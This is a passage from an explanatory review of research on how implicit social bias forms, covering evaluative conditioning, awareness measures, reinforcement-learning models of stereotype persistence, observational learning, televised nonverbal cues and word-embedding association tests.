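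The awareness measures were poor. Nearly half of the participants passed a harder awareness test but failed an easier one, which should rarely happen if the tests measure the same thing. The share of people who mentioned any systematic pairing ranged from 15 per cent at one site to 74 per cent at another. Aware people misclassified as unaware would normally raise the unaware group's preference, but it stayed near zero. A very small effect could exist, but if it were 0.03, the lowest of the four estimates, a researcher would need about 8,700 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

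All of these questions came at the end of the session, so they tested what people remembered and were willing to report. Kurdi and colleagues note that someone who had noticed a pairing might not mention it because they had forgotten it, didn't think it was "out of the ordinary", or just wanted to finish. An effect among people who report nothing would show liking without memory of the pairing, but they might still have been aware of it while they were learning. To test whether people can learn without awareness, an experimenter has to prevent them from noticing the pairing.

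### Pairings too brief to notice

One way to hide something from awareness is to show it for only a few hundredths of a second, with a meaningless pattern before and after it. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences*, did this in three experiments. They hid a neutral picture and paired it with a pleasant or unpleasant sound that was easy to hear. Many earlier studies had hidden the pleasant or unpleasant item instead, but people may be able to tell whether a picture is pleasant from a very short glimpse, and they could then learn from it consciously. Using sounds also let people attend to both items at once.

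In the first experiment, people heard pleasant or unpleasant recordings while a drawing of a car appeared for 17 or 1,000 milliseconds. After each trial, they tried to pick out the car from a set of eight. The second experiment used cartoon creatures and harmonious or jarring tones. The third left out the identification test, in case it had made people too analytical, and had them watch for a target, much as in the surveillance task. The table shows how much more people liked the pictures paired with pleasant sounds, again in standard deviations. For the first and third experiments, it includes only people who rated the pictures before doing anything else with them.

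| Experiment | People | Brief pictures | Pictures shown for 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 56 | 0.12 (17 ms) | 0.47 |
| Creatures | 37 | 0.06 (20 ms), −0.04 (30 ms) | 0.66 |
| Creatures, no picking-out test | 125 | 0.24 (20 ms) | 0.59 |

Pictures shown for a full second produced a clear effect every time. Brief pictures produced nothing reliable in the first two experiments, but the effect of 0.24 in the third is harder to dismiss. It fell short of the evidence threshold Heycke and colleagues had set in advance, and it disappeared when people chose between two creatures instead of rating them. It also weakened sharply when the researchers added 12 people they had excluded for knowing some of the other cartoons very well. Including them should not have affected ratings of the brief ones.

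Even a solid effect at 20 milliseconds would not have settled whether likes and dislikes can form without awareness, because the pictures were not truly invisible. In the second experiment, people picked out the 20-millisecond creatures 45 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Heycke and colleagues wanted the creatures to be just visible enough for an automatic process to act on them. This answers the objection that a hidden picture is too faint for any kind of learning, but it also means that some conscious glimpses could have produced the small effect.

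Other experimenters have shown pictures at the edge of vision, suppressed them visually, or given people a demanding second task. Corneille and Mertens conclude from this work that evaluative learning does not occur when people cannot consciously take in the pictures. Their conclusion is a little too firm given the third experiment, but the overall pattern of results supports it.

The best evidence for learning from unseen items comes from Greenwald and De Houwer's *Unconscious Conditioning* (2017). They showed people strings of four consonants, each followed by a familiar word from one of two categories. Each string always preceded words from the same category. People sorted the words more accurately when the usual string came first, even though the strings appeared too briefly for most of them to see. When the strings were clearly visible and the words came later, only people who were aware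 of the connection showed the effect. Greenwald and De Houwer concluded that conditioning has a conscious form and an unconscious form.

They measured how accurately people sorted words, so their result does not show that anyone came to like or dislike a string. Their case for unawareness also depended partly on a statistical estimate. They plotted each person's learning against their ability to tell the hidden strings apart, and the fitted line still showed some learning at zero ability. Noise in the ability measure flattens this line, which can make learning appear at zero ability when there is none. Christoph Stahl and Karoline Bading re-examined the finding in 2020 with more measures of awareness and concluded, in their paper's title, that conditioning with these hidden strings "requires perceptual awareness". The paper forms part of Bading's thesis (2021), *Does association formation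 contribute to evaluative conditioning*.

Research on learned fear also suggests that learning depends on awareness. A recent preregistered experiment, *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, recorded the brain's electrical activity while people learned which signals came before something unpleasant. Those who had not worked out the connection showed no sign of learning it in their behaviour or brain responses. The experimenters did not measure slower bodily reactions such as sweating, and they caution that learning about pleasant things might work differently.

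### Liking without a feeling of remembering

In 2012, Mandy Hütter and colleagues used a different method and got one of the strongest results in favour of unaware effects. They showed people each neutral item again and asked for a single answer, "pleasant" or "unpleasant". People were to answer for what the item had been paired with if they remembered it, and otherwise for how they felt about the item itself.

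One answer can't reveal whether it came from memory or from feeling, so Hütter and colleagues compared two groups. In one, memory and feeling led to the same button. In the other, the instructions set them against each other. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose that people remember the pairing for 40 per cent of the items, and that for the other 60 per cent their feeling matches the pairing 55 per cent of the time. If the first group reports what it remembers and the second has to press the opposite button, the shares of answers that match the pairing are:

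First group: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73

Second group: 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

The difference between the groups, 0.40, is how often people remembered the pairing. Dividing 0.33 by 0.60, the proportion of the time they didn't remember it, gives 0.55, which is how often their feelings matched the pairing when they didn't. Feelings unaffected by the pairings would match half the time, so anything above 0.50 suggests that the pairings influenced feelings without being remembered. Using a fuller version of this calculation, Hütter and colleagues found a small but statistically significant effect.

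In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) identify a weakness in this method. It relies on each person's own idea of what counts as remembering. A cautious person with a faint but correct memory may report a feeling instead, even though the memory could have shaped that feeling. Hütter and De Houwer later confirmed that the estimate of memory changes when people apply a stricter or looser standard.

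Stahl and colleagues gave people two sets of buttons, one for reporting a memory and one for reporting a feeling, to show whether they felt they remembered each item. In three experiments, they found no support for an effect of the pairings on items that people felt they did not remember. They call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns only the feeling of remembering at the moment of judgement. People's memories of the pairings were also biased towards their current feelings about the items, even when they thought they remembered.

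A more common method is to ask whether each item came with something pleasant or unpleasant, and to treat wrong answers as a lack of awareness. Ingendahl and colleagues show how this can hide an unaware effect. For example, someone who is afraid of dogs might see a stranger's face with a puppy, notice the pairing, dislike the stranger because of it, and later report that the face came with something unpleasant. The researcher, who classed puppies as pleasant, marks this answer wrong and counts the pairing as unnoticed. The conscious dislike is then recorded as an unaware effect in the wrong direction, which cancels out some of any real one. Ingendahl and colleagues calculate that about 4 per cent of people would find a typical "unpleasant" picture neutral or even pleasant.

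Ingendahl and colleagues therefore adjusted the memory test to allow for how each participant felt about the pictures. They expected this might uncover an effect that earlier studies had missed, but they found none in four experiments with 502 people. This is stronger evidence against the effect than the same result from the usual test would have been, because the adjustment removed a known bias against finding it.

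Some evidence still suggests that pairing can work without awareness. Waroquier, Abadie and Dienes, in *Distinguishing the role of conscious and unconscious knowledge in evaluative conditioning*, developed a method for separating conscious from unconscious knowledge of the pairings, and Ingendahl and colleagues list their work among the studies that found effects without awareness. A recent eye-tracking paper, *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning*, describes studies in which the same item appeared with both pleasant and unpleasant things. People developed mixed feelings about the item, and awareness of the pairings made little difference. This exception deserves more attention than it has had, because most laboratory pairings are consistent, whereas a real accent belongs to both pleasant and unpleasant people.

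### Noticing, forgetting and keeping the liking

People may be unable to explain a dislike even if they consciously noticed the pairing that created it. A recruiter might have noticed years ago that the criminals in a favourite drama all had the same accent, and even remarked on it. The recruiter has since forgotten the drama, but the accent still sounds slightly untrustworthy. The recruiter lacks source awareness, even though the learning was conscious. Dual-process and propositional theories both allow for this.

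It is plausible that people notice a pairing, forget it and keep the preference it created, but the experiments above offer less support for this than one might expect. Such people would have been among the 1,007 who reported nothing in the surveillance task, and that group showed almost no preference. Stahl and colleagues likewise found no effect when people felt they did not remember. But laboratory sessions are short, and people who forget a pairing that quickly may never have taken it in properly. Conditioned likes can last for days or weeks, so a fair test would record what people notice during learning and measure both their liking and their memory long afterwards, which none of these experiments did.

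There is better evidence for a partial kind of forgetting. Stahl and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, the effect depended on people remembering whether an item had come with something pleasant or unpleasant, but they did not need to remember exactly what that thing was. Similarly, the recruiter could forget the drama and keep only a sense that the accent goes with something bad. If asked, the recruiter could report that association, but might find it hard to judge whether it was a good reason to dislike the accent.

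Conscious learning can also produce responses that feel automatic. Corneille and Mertens describe an experiment in which people's scores on indirect tests quickly reversed after they read that Gandhi had prevented his wife from receiving a treatment that could have saved her life. Similarly, people stop showing a learned bodily fear response soon after an experimenter tells them there will be no more shocks. A fast, unintended reaction to a name or an accent is therefore no evidence that the person learned it without noticing.

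Corneille and Mertens accept that people are often unaware of what influences their judgements, but think much of this unawareness arises after learning. They also share the worry that calling a bias unconscious excuses people. If pairings mostly work on people who notice them, the recruiter had at least some chance to question the drama's casting at the time.

Implicit bias requires only a lack of impact awareness, and these experiments hardly tested for it. Participants in the surveillance task were asked what they had noticed about the pairings, but never whether they thought the pairings had influenced their choices. A participant could have described both pairings perfectly and still believed they preferred one creature for its colour.

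## How do rewards and watching others turn stereotypes into preferences?

In the conditioning experiments, people only looked at pairings. Outside the laboratory, they also choose whom to deal with, see how it turns out and watch others do the same. A recruiter might hear that people from a certain town are unreliable, give a few of them a trial shift anyway, and remember how it went. Psychologists call learning from the results of one's own choices instrumental learning. Someone trying to learn which individuals are reliable in this way may come to prefer a whole group without meaning to.

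A stereotype can survive this kind of experience even when both groups behave identically, and people who only watch the choices can pick up the preference. It is less clear that this happens without awareness. People often report that one group treated them better, so they have content awareness, but they may be wrong about where the belief came from.

### The sharing game

Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, ran eight studies to find out whether hearing a stereotype changes how people learn from members of the group. Their sharing game works as follows:

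1. The participant reads about two groups. Group A comes from a rich society with little crime, and others often see its members as honest and generous. Group B comes from a poor society with a lot of crime, and others often see its members as hostile and dishonest. The descriptions draw on American stereotypes of White and Black people but never mention race, so existing racial attitudes should not affect the results.
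2. The participant meets four players from each group, shown as cartoon avatars. In each group, one player shares on 70 per cent of rounds, one on 60, one on 40 and one on 30, so both groups average 50 per cent.
3. In each of 160 training rounds, the participant sees one player from each group and has two seconds to choose between them. The chosen player then shares a point or keeps it. Shared points turn into cash.
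4. In 96 test rounds, the participant chooses between every possible pairing of an A player with a B player. The choices still earn money, but the participant no longer sees the results.

The experimenters told participants that players differed and asked them to learn who shared most. Someone who did this perfectly would favour neither group. Participants learned to choose the more generous players, but they also favoured Group A over equally generous players from Group B.

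| Study | People | What was different | Effect of group on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | Took place in a laboratory | 0.52 |
| 2 | 62 | Took place online | 0.79 |
| 3 | 87 | Added tests of memory, beliefs and trust | 0.48 |
| 4 | 105 | Descriptions left out wealth | 0.36 |
| 5 | 124 | People watched a Study 2 participant play and never read the descriptions | 0.32 |
| 6 | 106 | Experimenters called the stereotypes unreliable | 0.57 |
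| 7 | 154 | As in Study 6, and people had to pass a quiz on the instructions | 0.44 |
| 8 | 154 | People watched a Study 7 participant play and never read the descriptions | 0.19 |

The last column gives coefficients from a logistic regression, a standard way of analysing choices between two options. A coefficient of zero would mean the group made no difference, and all eight effects are statistically significant. Study 4 rules out the possibility that people simply expected the richer group to be generous.

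In Studies 6 and 7, the most relevant to bias, the experimenters warned people that the descriptions were unreliable stereotypes and told them to attend only to what each player did. In Study 7, participants could not start until they had correctly stated that their task was to choose by individual feedback and ignore the stereotype. Group membership was irrelevant by that standard, yet it still affected their choices. The effect was no smaller than in Study 4, where people read similar descriptions without any warning.

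The kind of stereotype probably matters too. A 2025 follow-up, *Effects of moral stereotypes on the formation and persistence of group preferences*, found that stereotypes about morality influenced impressions more than other stereotypes and spread more readily to new members of the group. The original descriptions included several moral traits, such as honesty, so milder stereotypes might have less effect.

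### How a stereotype outlasts the evidence

Schultner and colleagues explain the results with a simple learning rule. The participant has an expectation, Q, of how often a player will share, and updates it after each round:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R − Q(t))

R is 1 if the player shared and 0 if not. The part in brackets is the surprise, which is the difference between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the surprise goes into the new expectation. If α is 0, the person learns nothing, and if it is 1, their new expectation depends only on the latest round.

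A second formula, called softmax, turns the expectations into choices:

Chance of choosing A = e^(Q_A/β) / (e^(Q_A/β) + e^(Q_B/β))

The number β is called the temperature. When it is low, the person nearly always picks the player with the higher expectation. When it is high, they choose almost at random.

The stereotype enters this model in two places. It gives the groups different starting values, and it lets the person learn from them at different rates. Suppose that players in both groups really share half the time, but the stereotype leads someone to expect 0.7 from Group A and 0.3 from Group B. (The published model sets the starting values equally far above and below zero, but these are easier to read as sharing rates.) The person learns from A at a rate of 0.10 and from B at only 0.05. If every result equals the average of 0.5, each update removes a fixed share of the remaining error.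 After 20 results from each group:

Q_A = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.52

Q_B = 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.43

At a temperature of 0.1, the person now picks A about 72 per cent of the time. If the learning rate were 0.10 for both groups, the person would pick A about 62 per cent of the time, so slow learning about B adds about 10 percentage points. But the bias would eventually disappear. After 100 results from each group, the person would pick A barely more than half the time.

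Schultner and colleagues compared this model with several alternatives. In one, people started with different expectations but learned about both groups at the same rate. In another, they ignored the stereotype and learned only from behaviour. In a third, they relied on the stereotype and learned nothing. The model in which both starting values and learning rates differed fitted the choices best. In the first three studies, people expected less from Group B at the start, then raised their expectations too little when its members shared.

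*Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* (Nafcha and Hertz, 2024) found something similar without giving anyone a stereotype. Its 680 participants played an online game about collecting stars, most of them after choosing an orange or blue team. Players could give up a move to "zap" someone out of the game for three turns. The other players were computer programs that behaved the same way whatever their colour, but participants zapped the other team more. The best explanation again involved different starting expectations and learning rates. Participants learned more readily from the other team's aggression, and when one of its members held back, they were less likely to give the others credit. Together, the two models suggest that people notice bad behaviour more quickly than good behaviour in a group they distrust.

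### Did the participants know?

Schultner and colleagues conclude that participants seemed unaware of the stereotype's influence. Participants did remember the stereotype itself, matching traits to the right group 75 per cent of the time in Study 3. The case for unawareness depends on two other measures.

After the game, participants estimated how often each player had shared. They gave higher estimates for Group A, although both groups had shared equally often. Schultner and colleagues take this to mean that people attributed their preference to the players' behaviour rather than to the description. If so, participants lacked source awareness, and this claim is the more convincing part of the argument.

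In Study 3, the group still affected choices after the researchers adjusted for these estimates, and they interpreted the remaining effect as an influence separate from people's beliefs. But the adjustment cut the effect from 0.48 to 0.21, so beliefs may explain much of it. Measurement error could explain some of the rest, because a single estimate for each player measures what someone thinks only roughly, and adjusting for it removes only part of a belief's influence.

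The other measure was a trust game at the end of Study 3, in which participants decided, with no time limit, how much of their winnings to entrust to each player. They entrusted more to players who had shared more, and a player's group had no statistically significant effect on the amount. Schultner and colleagues infer that people could keep the stereotype from influencing their choices when they had time to think, but not when they chose quickly.

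This result is weaker than it looks because each person made only eight trust decisions, compared with 96 test choices, which made the trust game much less likely to detect a bias. The estimated effect still favoured Group A, at 0.63 (95 per cent interval −0.19 to 1.45). The result is compatible with both no bias and a modest one.

The two measures are also hard to reconcile. Anyone who sincerely believed that Group A shared more should have trusted it with more money. If participants were deliberately suppressing the stereotype, they must have suspected that it could affect them, and that suspicion would be a form of impact awareness. Schultner and colleagues do not report asking participants directly whether the descriptions had influenced their choices.

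Some participants may have used the descriptions on purpose, as a doctor uses the fact that a disease is common in a certain region. Schultner and colleagues reply that the model in which people relied on the stereotype and learned nothing fitted worst. This rules out the possibility that people ignored the feedback, but they could still have deliberately weighed it together with the description. Studies 6 and 7 are stronger evidence against deliberate use, because participants knew that the descriptions were unreliable and could lose money by following them.

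A version of the game with real racial groups produced a different pattern. In *Race Effects on Impression Formation in Social Interaction*, White Americans chose between Black and White players who shared equally often. Their choices favoured White players, but their estimates of how often players had shared did not. They may have been unaware of the preference, or just careful about what they said about race, which they had no reason to be with invented groups. The bias in choices was stronger among people who openly expressed prejudice, and those people probably knew something about their attitudes.

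### Avoiding people preserves mistakes

In the example above, the person received 20 results from each group, but people seldom sample so evenly. Someone who starts out expecting 0.7 from A and 0.3 from B would choose A about 98 per cent of the time. Suppose that 36 of the 40 results come from A and four from B. The person's expectations would then be about 0.50 for A and 0.34 for B, and they would choose A 84 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent after an even split. They would be right about A but still wrong about B, and would have little reason to check.

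*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) showed how this happens with a computer game about beans. Players saw beans that varied in shape and number of speckles, and decided whether to eat each one. Good beans added ten units of energy and bad ones took ten away. Players who refused a bean never found out whether it was good or bad.

In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then classified them as good or bad. They classified 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 per cent of the good ones. A player who wrongly trusts a bad bean eats it and discovers the mistake, but one who wrongly avoids a good bean doesn't find out that it is good.

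Fazio and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because bad experiences are more memorable. In a study of 208 other students, some saw what every bean would have done, including the beans they refused. These students learned about good and bad beans equally well. If bad experiences were just more memorable, they should still have remembered the bad beans better.

A second bias remained despite full feedback. Students tended to classify unfamiliar beans as bad, even when a bean resembled good and bad ones equally. If people treat strangers the same way, one bad experience with someone could make them avoid others who merely look or sound like that person.

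A person can also form a false view of a group without a bad experience or an existing stereotype. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, invented a city with four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. Participants ran a small business there and chose a helper in each of 40 rounds. In the main condition, helpers from every group earned them a point 90 per cent of the time.

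The researchers first worked out what a sensible decision-maker would do. It keeps a count of successes and failures for each group and estimates the chance of success as:

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The decision-maker starts by estimating that each group has a 1/2 chance of helping. If the first Reku helps, its estimate for the Rekus rises to 2/3, and if the second helps too, it rises to 3/4. The estimates for the other three groups stay at 1/2 because it hasn't tried them. It then chooses each group in proportion to the chance that the group is the best one, so it keeps returning to the Rekus. Because 90 per cent of helpers succeed, it seldom has a reason to try another group. It earns plenty of points but never discovers that the other groups are just as good. The argument doesn't depend on human psychology, so a language model choosing among partners could make the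 same mistake.

People behaved much as the model predicted. Those who chose freely in the first experiment met their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. Afterwards, they estimated how many times out of 100 each group would earn them a point.

| Experiment | How people met the groups | Average estimates for the four groups (true value 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose for themselves | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
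| 1 | Met each group ten times | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| 2 | Chose for themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| 2 | Saw another player's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 |
| 2 | Met each group ten times | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

Even people who met every group the same number of times thought the groups differed, so free choice accounts only for the extra spread in beliefs. That extra spread was large in the first experiment and much smaller in the second, which had about five times as many people. Participants stated these beliefs when asked, so they had content awareness. They could also have worked out that they had hardly met some groups, but the estimates suggest they did not allow for this enough.

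In the second experiment, some people didn't choose their partners but saw the partners and results of someone who did. Their estimates were as lopsided as those of the people who chose. The skewed sample was therefore enough to produce the bias, even when someone else's choices had skewed it.

Avoidance cannot fully explain the results of the sharing game. Schultner and colleagues told participants that only one of the two players would share in each round. If the chosen player kept the point, a participant could infer that the other would have shared it. Participants could therefore learn about the players they avoided, although they may not have bothered to make the inference.

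Without feedback, a stereotype may grow stronger. A report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes experiments by the researcher Cox in which people judged strangers and some participants never learned whether they were right. Those participants relied on stereotypes more over time and tended to misremember the experimenters as having confirmed their assumptions.

It is still uncertain when avoidance preserves a false belief. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two identical bags after a misleading start that made one bag look better. When most draws were good, the false belief survived 84 free choices among the 147 people trying to avoid losses, but not clearly among the 149 trying to win points. The first group still thought the bags differed by 7 percentage points, and the second by 4. These figures are so close that the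 difference between the groups may not be real.

Experience can also reduce bias. *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias* found that such learning weakened people's tendency to approach members of their own group but did not change their more favourable impressions of the group. A recruiter might start interviewing candidates from the distrusted town and still think less of them.

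### Learning from television

Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009), in *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, studied facial expressions and body language on television. They took silent clips from 11 popular American programmes with Black and White characters of similar status, and edited out the featured character. Viewers who did not know the programmes rated how well the other people on screen treated the unseen character. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 0.16 for White characters and −0.04 for Black characters.

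Among 53 White students, those who watched the more biased programmes had more pro-White IAT scores. Their existing attitudes might have influenced what they watched, so the researchers ran two experiments with another 97 White participants. Some saw clips in which people treated White characters warmly and Black characters coldly, and others saw the opposite. The first group then had more pro-White IAT scores. All these results were barely statistically significant, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. One such value is unremarkable, but a series of them suggests that the effects are less certain than the number of studies implies.

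Weisbuch and colleagues tested awareness with 22 other people. They told these viewers that the clips contained a hidden pattern, then asked whether Black characters had been treated better or worse than White ones. Half answered correctly, as they would have by guessing. The question was sensible because it named the pattern and required an answer, but 22 people are far too few. If 70 per cent of viewers could detect the pattern, a test this small would have had less than a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result. These viewers also did not take the IAT, so we can't tell whether the people whose scores changed had noticed anything.

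The test concerned source awareness. Viewers in a further experiment showed some content awareness, because they said they liked the characters others had treated well. Those who saw the pro-Black clips also reported less racial prejudice on a questionnaire.

*Bias Contagion Across Racial Group Boundaries* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 91 Asian and Pacific Islander students, who belonged to neither of the groups on screen. The biased clips again led to more pro-White IAT scores. The students then talked to a Black or a White experimenter. Those who had seen the biased clips were slightly less friendly when the conversation turned to race, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They were no colder towards Black experimenters than White ones. They may have learned that conversations between people of different races tend to be awkward,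 which would make them wary of both.

Kurdi and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that such learning goes unnoticed. They showed people examples that paired Black people with good things and White people with bad things. Scores on an indirect measure of racial bias moved further towards neutral in people who recalled the pairings better, and moved reliably when the experimenters drew attention to the pattern. Learning from body language may work differently, but the result fits the conditioning experiments, in which people who noticed nothing learned little.

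### Copying another person's choices

People can also learn by watching whom someone else chooses. A new recruiter might watch a senior colleague draw up shortlists and assume that the candidates who keep appearing on them are the best. Schultner, Lindström and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 1,550 people (*Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, 2024). Each observer watched a recording of an earlier participant, the demonstrator, playing the sharing game. Only the demonstrator had read the group descriptions. Observers then made their own choices for money.

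In the first experiment, the 290 observers learned which players shared most, but they also favoured the group that demonstrators tended to prefer. The more biased the demonstrator, the more biased the observer was likely to be, with a correlation of 0.29. The researchers extended the learning rule to account for this:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R − Q(t)) + κ(A − Q(t))

A is 1 when the demonstrator picks the player, and κ is the rate of learning from that choice. Suppose an observer expects a player to share half the time, α is 0.10, and κ is 0.05. The demonstrator picks the player, who keeps the point. The result alone would lower the expectation from 0.50 to 0.45, but the demonstrator's choice raises it by 0.025, so it falls only to 0.475. A player can therefore gain value just by being chosen often. In the data, as in this example, results had about twice as much effect as choices.

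Observers in the first experiment wrongly thought that the preferred group had shared more. They correctly reported that demonstrators favoured generous players, but failed to notice that demonstrators also favoured one group. The researchers concluded that observers had absorbed a bias they did not know was there.

However, the observers had little bias to notice, because these demonstrators had picked the favoured group only about 54 per cent of the time on average. In the fifth experiment, the researchers used more strongly biased demonstrators, and observers did report the group preference. They still favoured the same group and again thought, mistakenly, that its members had shared more.

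The experimenters told some observers that a computer had made the selections at random, so these observers had no grounds to think the demonstrator had a good reason for preferring one group. They still copied the bias at least as much as other observers did. In another experiment, observers saw the results for both players in every round, including the player the demonstrator had passed over. This did not reduce the effect, so missing information cannot explain it.

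Observers' beliefs about the demonstrator still made some difference. In the last experiment, the correlation between the demonstrator's bias and the observer's was 0.51 when observers thought the demonstrator had done well on a reasoning test, and 0.30 when they thought the demonstrator had done badly. A new recruiter may therefore be most likely to pick up a bias from the colleague whose judgement they most respect.

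## How much of the bias is already in language and surroundings?

A new recruiter may absorb bias from a senior colleague, but also from decades of reading and listening and from the places they have lived. Average IAT scores closely resemble the patterns in ordinary text, and they vary from place to place in ways that often fit local history. It is much harder to show that people got their attitudes from language or their surroundings.

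### The company words keep

English speakers rarely say that something caused happiness. The words that most often follow "cause" include "problems", "death", "damage" and "pain". Linguists call a word's tendency to appear near good or bad words semantic prosody. The word itself can be neutral. People rate "cause" 5.13 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant).

*Semantic prosody* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2023) reviews experiments on whether such words affect judgements. In one, 405 people read that a substance either "causes" or "produces" endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue, a made-up medical outcome. Of those who read "causes", 73 per cent thought endocrination was bad, compared with 49 per cent of those who read "produces". In another, 607 people rated a bank's slogan. "We lend more than money" scored 3.21 out of 5 and "we loan more than money" scored 2.99.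 The researchers argue that this is because "lend" usually appears with more positive words.

The largest difference came from a story about a politician whose legislation had "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. Readers guessed how much the families would like it, and the averages were 3.0 out of 7 for "caused" and 5.3 for "produced". But the verb probably changed the meaning here, because "produced additional work" suggests jobs, while "caused additional work" suggests a burden. Even with endocrination, a reader could reasonably treat the word "causes" as evidence that the writer considered the outcome harmful, and perhaps do so quite consciously.

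In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022), the same researchers tried to rule out such reasoning with an indirect test called evaluative priming. A student saw a verb for a fifth of a second and then, as quickly as possible, classified a noun such as "sunshine" or "greed" as positive or negative. People usually do this faster when both words are pleasant or both are unpleasant. Four of the verbs usually appear with positive words (gain, guarantee, restore, provide) and four with negative words (cause, commit, ease, peddle).

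The 78 students classified negative nouns in 659 milliseconds after a verb that usually appears with negative words, and in 675 after one that usually appears with positive words. They classified positive nouns in 655 and 629 milliseconds, respectively. In a second experiment, 89 students classified pictures instead, and the differences grew to 46 and 37 milliseconds, about as large as those for strongly pleasant and unpleasant verbs. Control verbs with similar pleasantness ratings, but no tendency to appear with one kind of word more than the other, did not produce this pattern in either experiment.

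These results suggest that a word can have good or bad associations that people do not report when they rate it. This is only indirect evidence about content awareness, because the ratings came from other people in an earlier study. The students themselves might have said that "cause" sounded negative. The ratings also do not show whether the people who judged endocrination knew that the verb had swayed them, which is the impact awareness that matters for implicit bias.

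Eight verbs are also a small sample of the language. Hauser and Schwarz estimated how common such words are by comparing the pleasantness of 13,772 words with that of the words that usually appear near them, and found 307 candidates. Labels for people can also differ in the words that appear near them. "Black" often appears near words about discrimination and "African American" near words about equality. Hauser and Schwarz describe a study by Hall and colleagues in which people concerned about equality donated more to organisations with "African American" in the name, while people concerned about discrimination donated more to those with "Black".

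### Measuring associations in text

Researchers can use word embeddings to compare the contexts of every word in a large collection of text. A program gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. If we picture each vector as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

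In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings to run a version of the IAT on text. Their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan), describes the method in detail. They took a ready-made embedding called GloVe, with 300 numbers for each word, which its makers had trained on about 840 billion words from the web. For any word *w*, they calculated:

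s(w, A, B) = mean cosine(w, a) − mean cosine(w, b)

A is a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones. The first average covers every word *a* in A, and the second every word *b* in B. A positive result means that *w* is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two groups of names, X and Y, they used an effect size:

Effect size = (mean s for X − mean s for Y) / standard deviation of s across all the names

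A small example with invented cosines shows how this works:

| Name | love | peace | filth | grief | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heather | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Katie | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11 |
| Latonya | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.03 |
| Ebony | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 − 0.12 = 0.07 |

The average score is 0.13 for Heather and Katie and 0.05 for Latonya and Ebony, a difference of 0.08. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.045, gives an effect size of about 1.8. The highest possible value is 2.

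To test whether chance could produce this result, the researchers shuffled the names between the two groups and counted how often the difference was larger. Four names can be divided evenly between two groups in only six ways, so chance would produce a split this clean one time in six. The real tests used more words, in most cases the same lists that psychologists had used with people.

| Comparison | People who took the IAT | IAT effect size | Text effect size |
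|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| White and Black American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male and female terms, mathematics and arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male and female terms, science and arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

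Every association went in the same direction in the text as in people. The researchers also tested names from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sent out nearly 5,000 otherwise identical CVs and found that White-sounding names brought 50 per cent more interview offers. In the embedding, the White-sounding names were also closer to pleasant words.

This was the first demonstration that the statistics of ordinary text alone can reproduce the pattern of IAT results. GloVe learned only from text, without an upbringing, membership in a social group or any experience of insects. It is also far simpler than the models behind today's chatbots. Apsel and Jones (2026) report in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that some of these newer models still make stereotyped associations on similar tests.

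The two columns of effect sizes measure different things. The IAT figure divides an average difference in speed by the variation among people. The text figure divides an average difference in cosine by the variation among words, so it shows how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. If every cosine in the example above were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.8. The 1.81 for career and family therefore doesn't mean that text is more biased than people.

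The embedding also mixes several reasons why a name might appear near unpleasant words. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the method measures explicit and implicit bias without separating them. GloVe's training text may have included openly hostile writing along with innocent sentences in which a name happened to occur near bad news. Some associations reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of a job title to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women.

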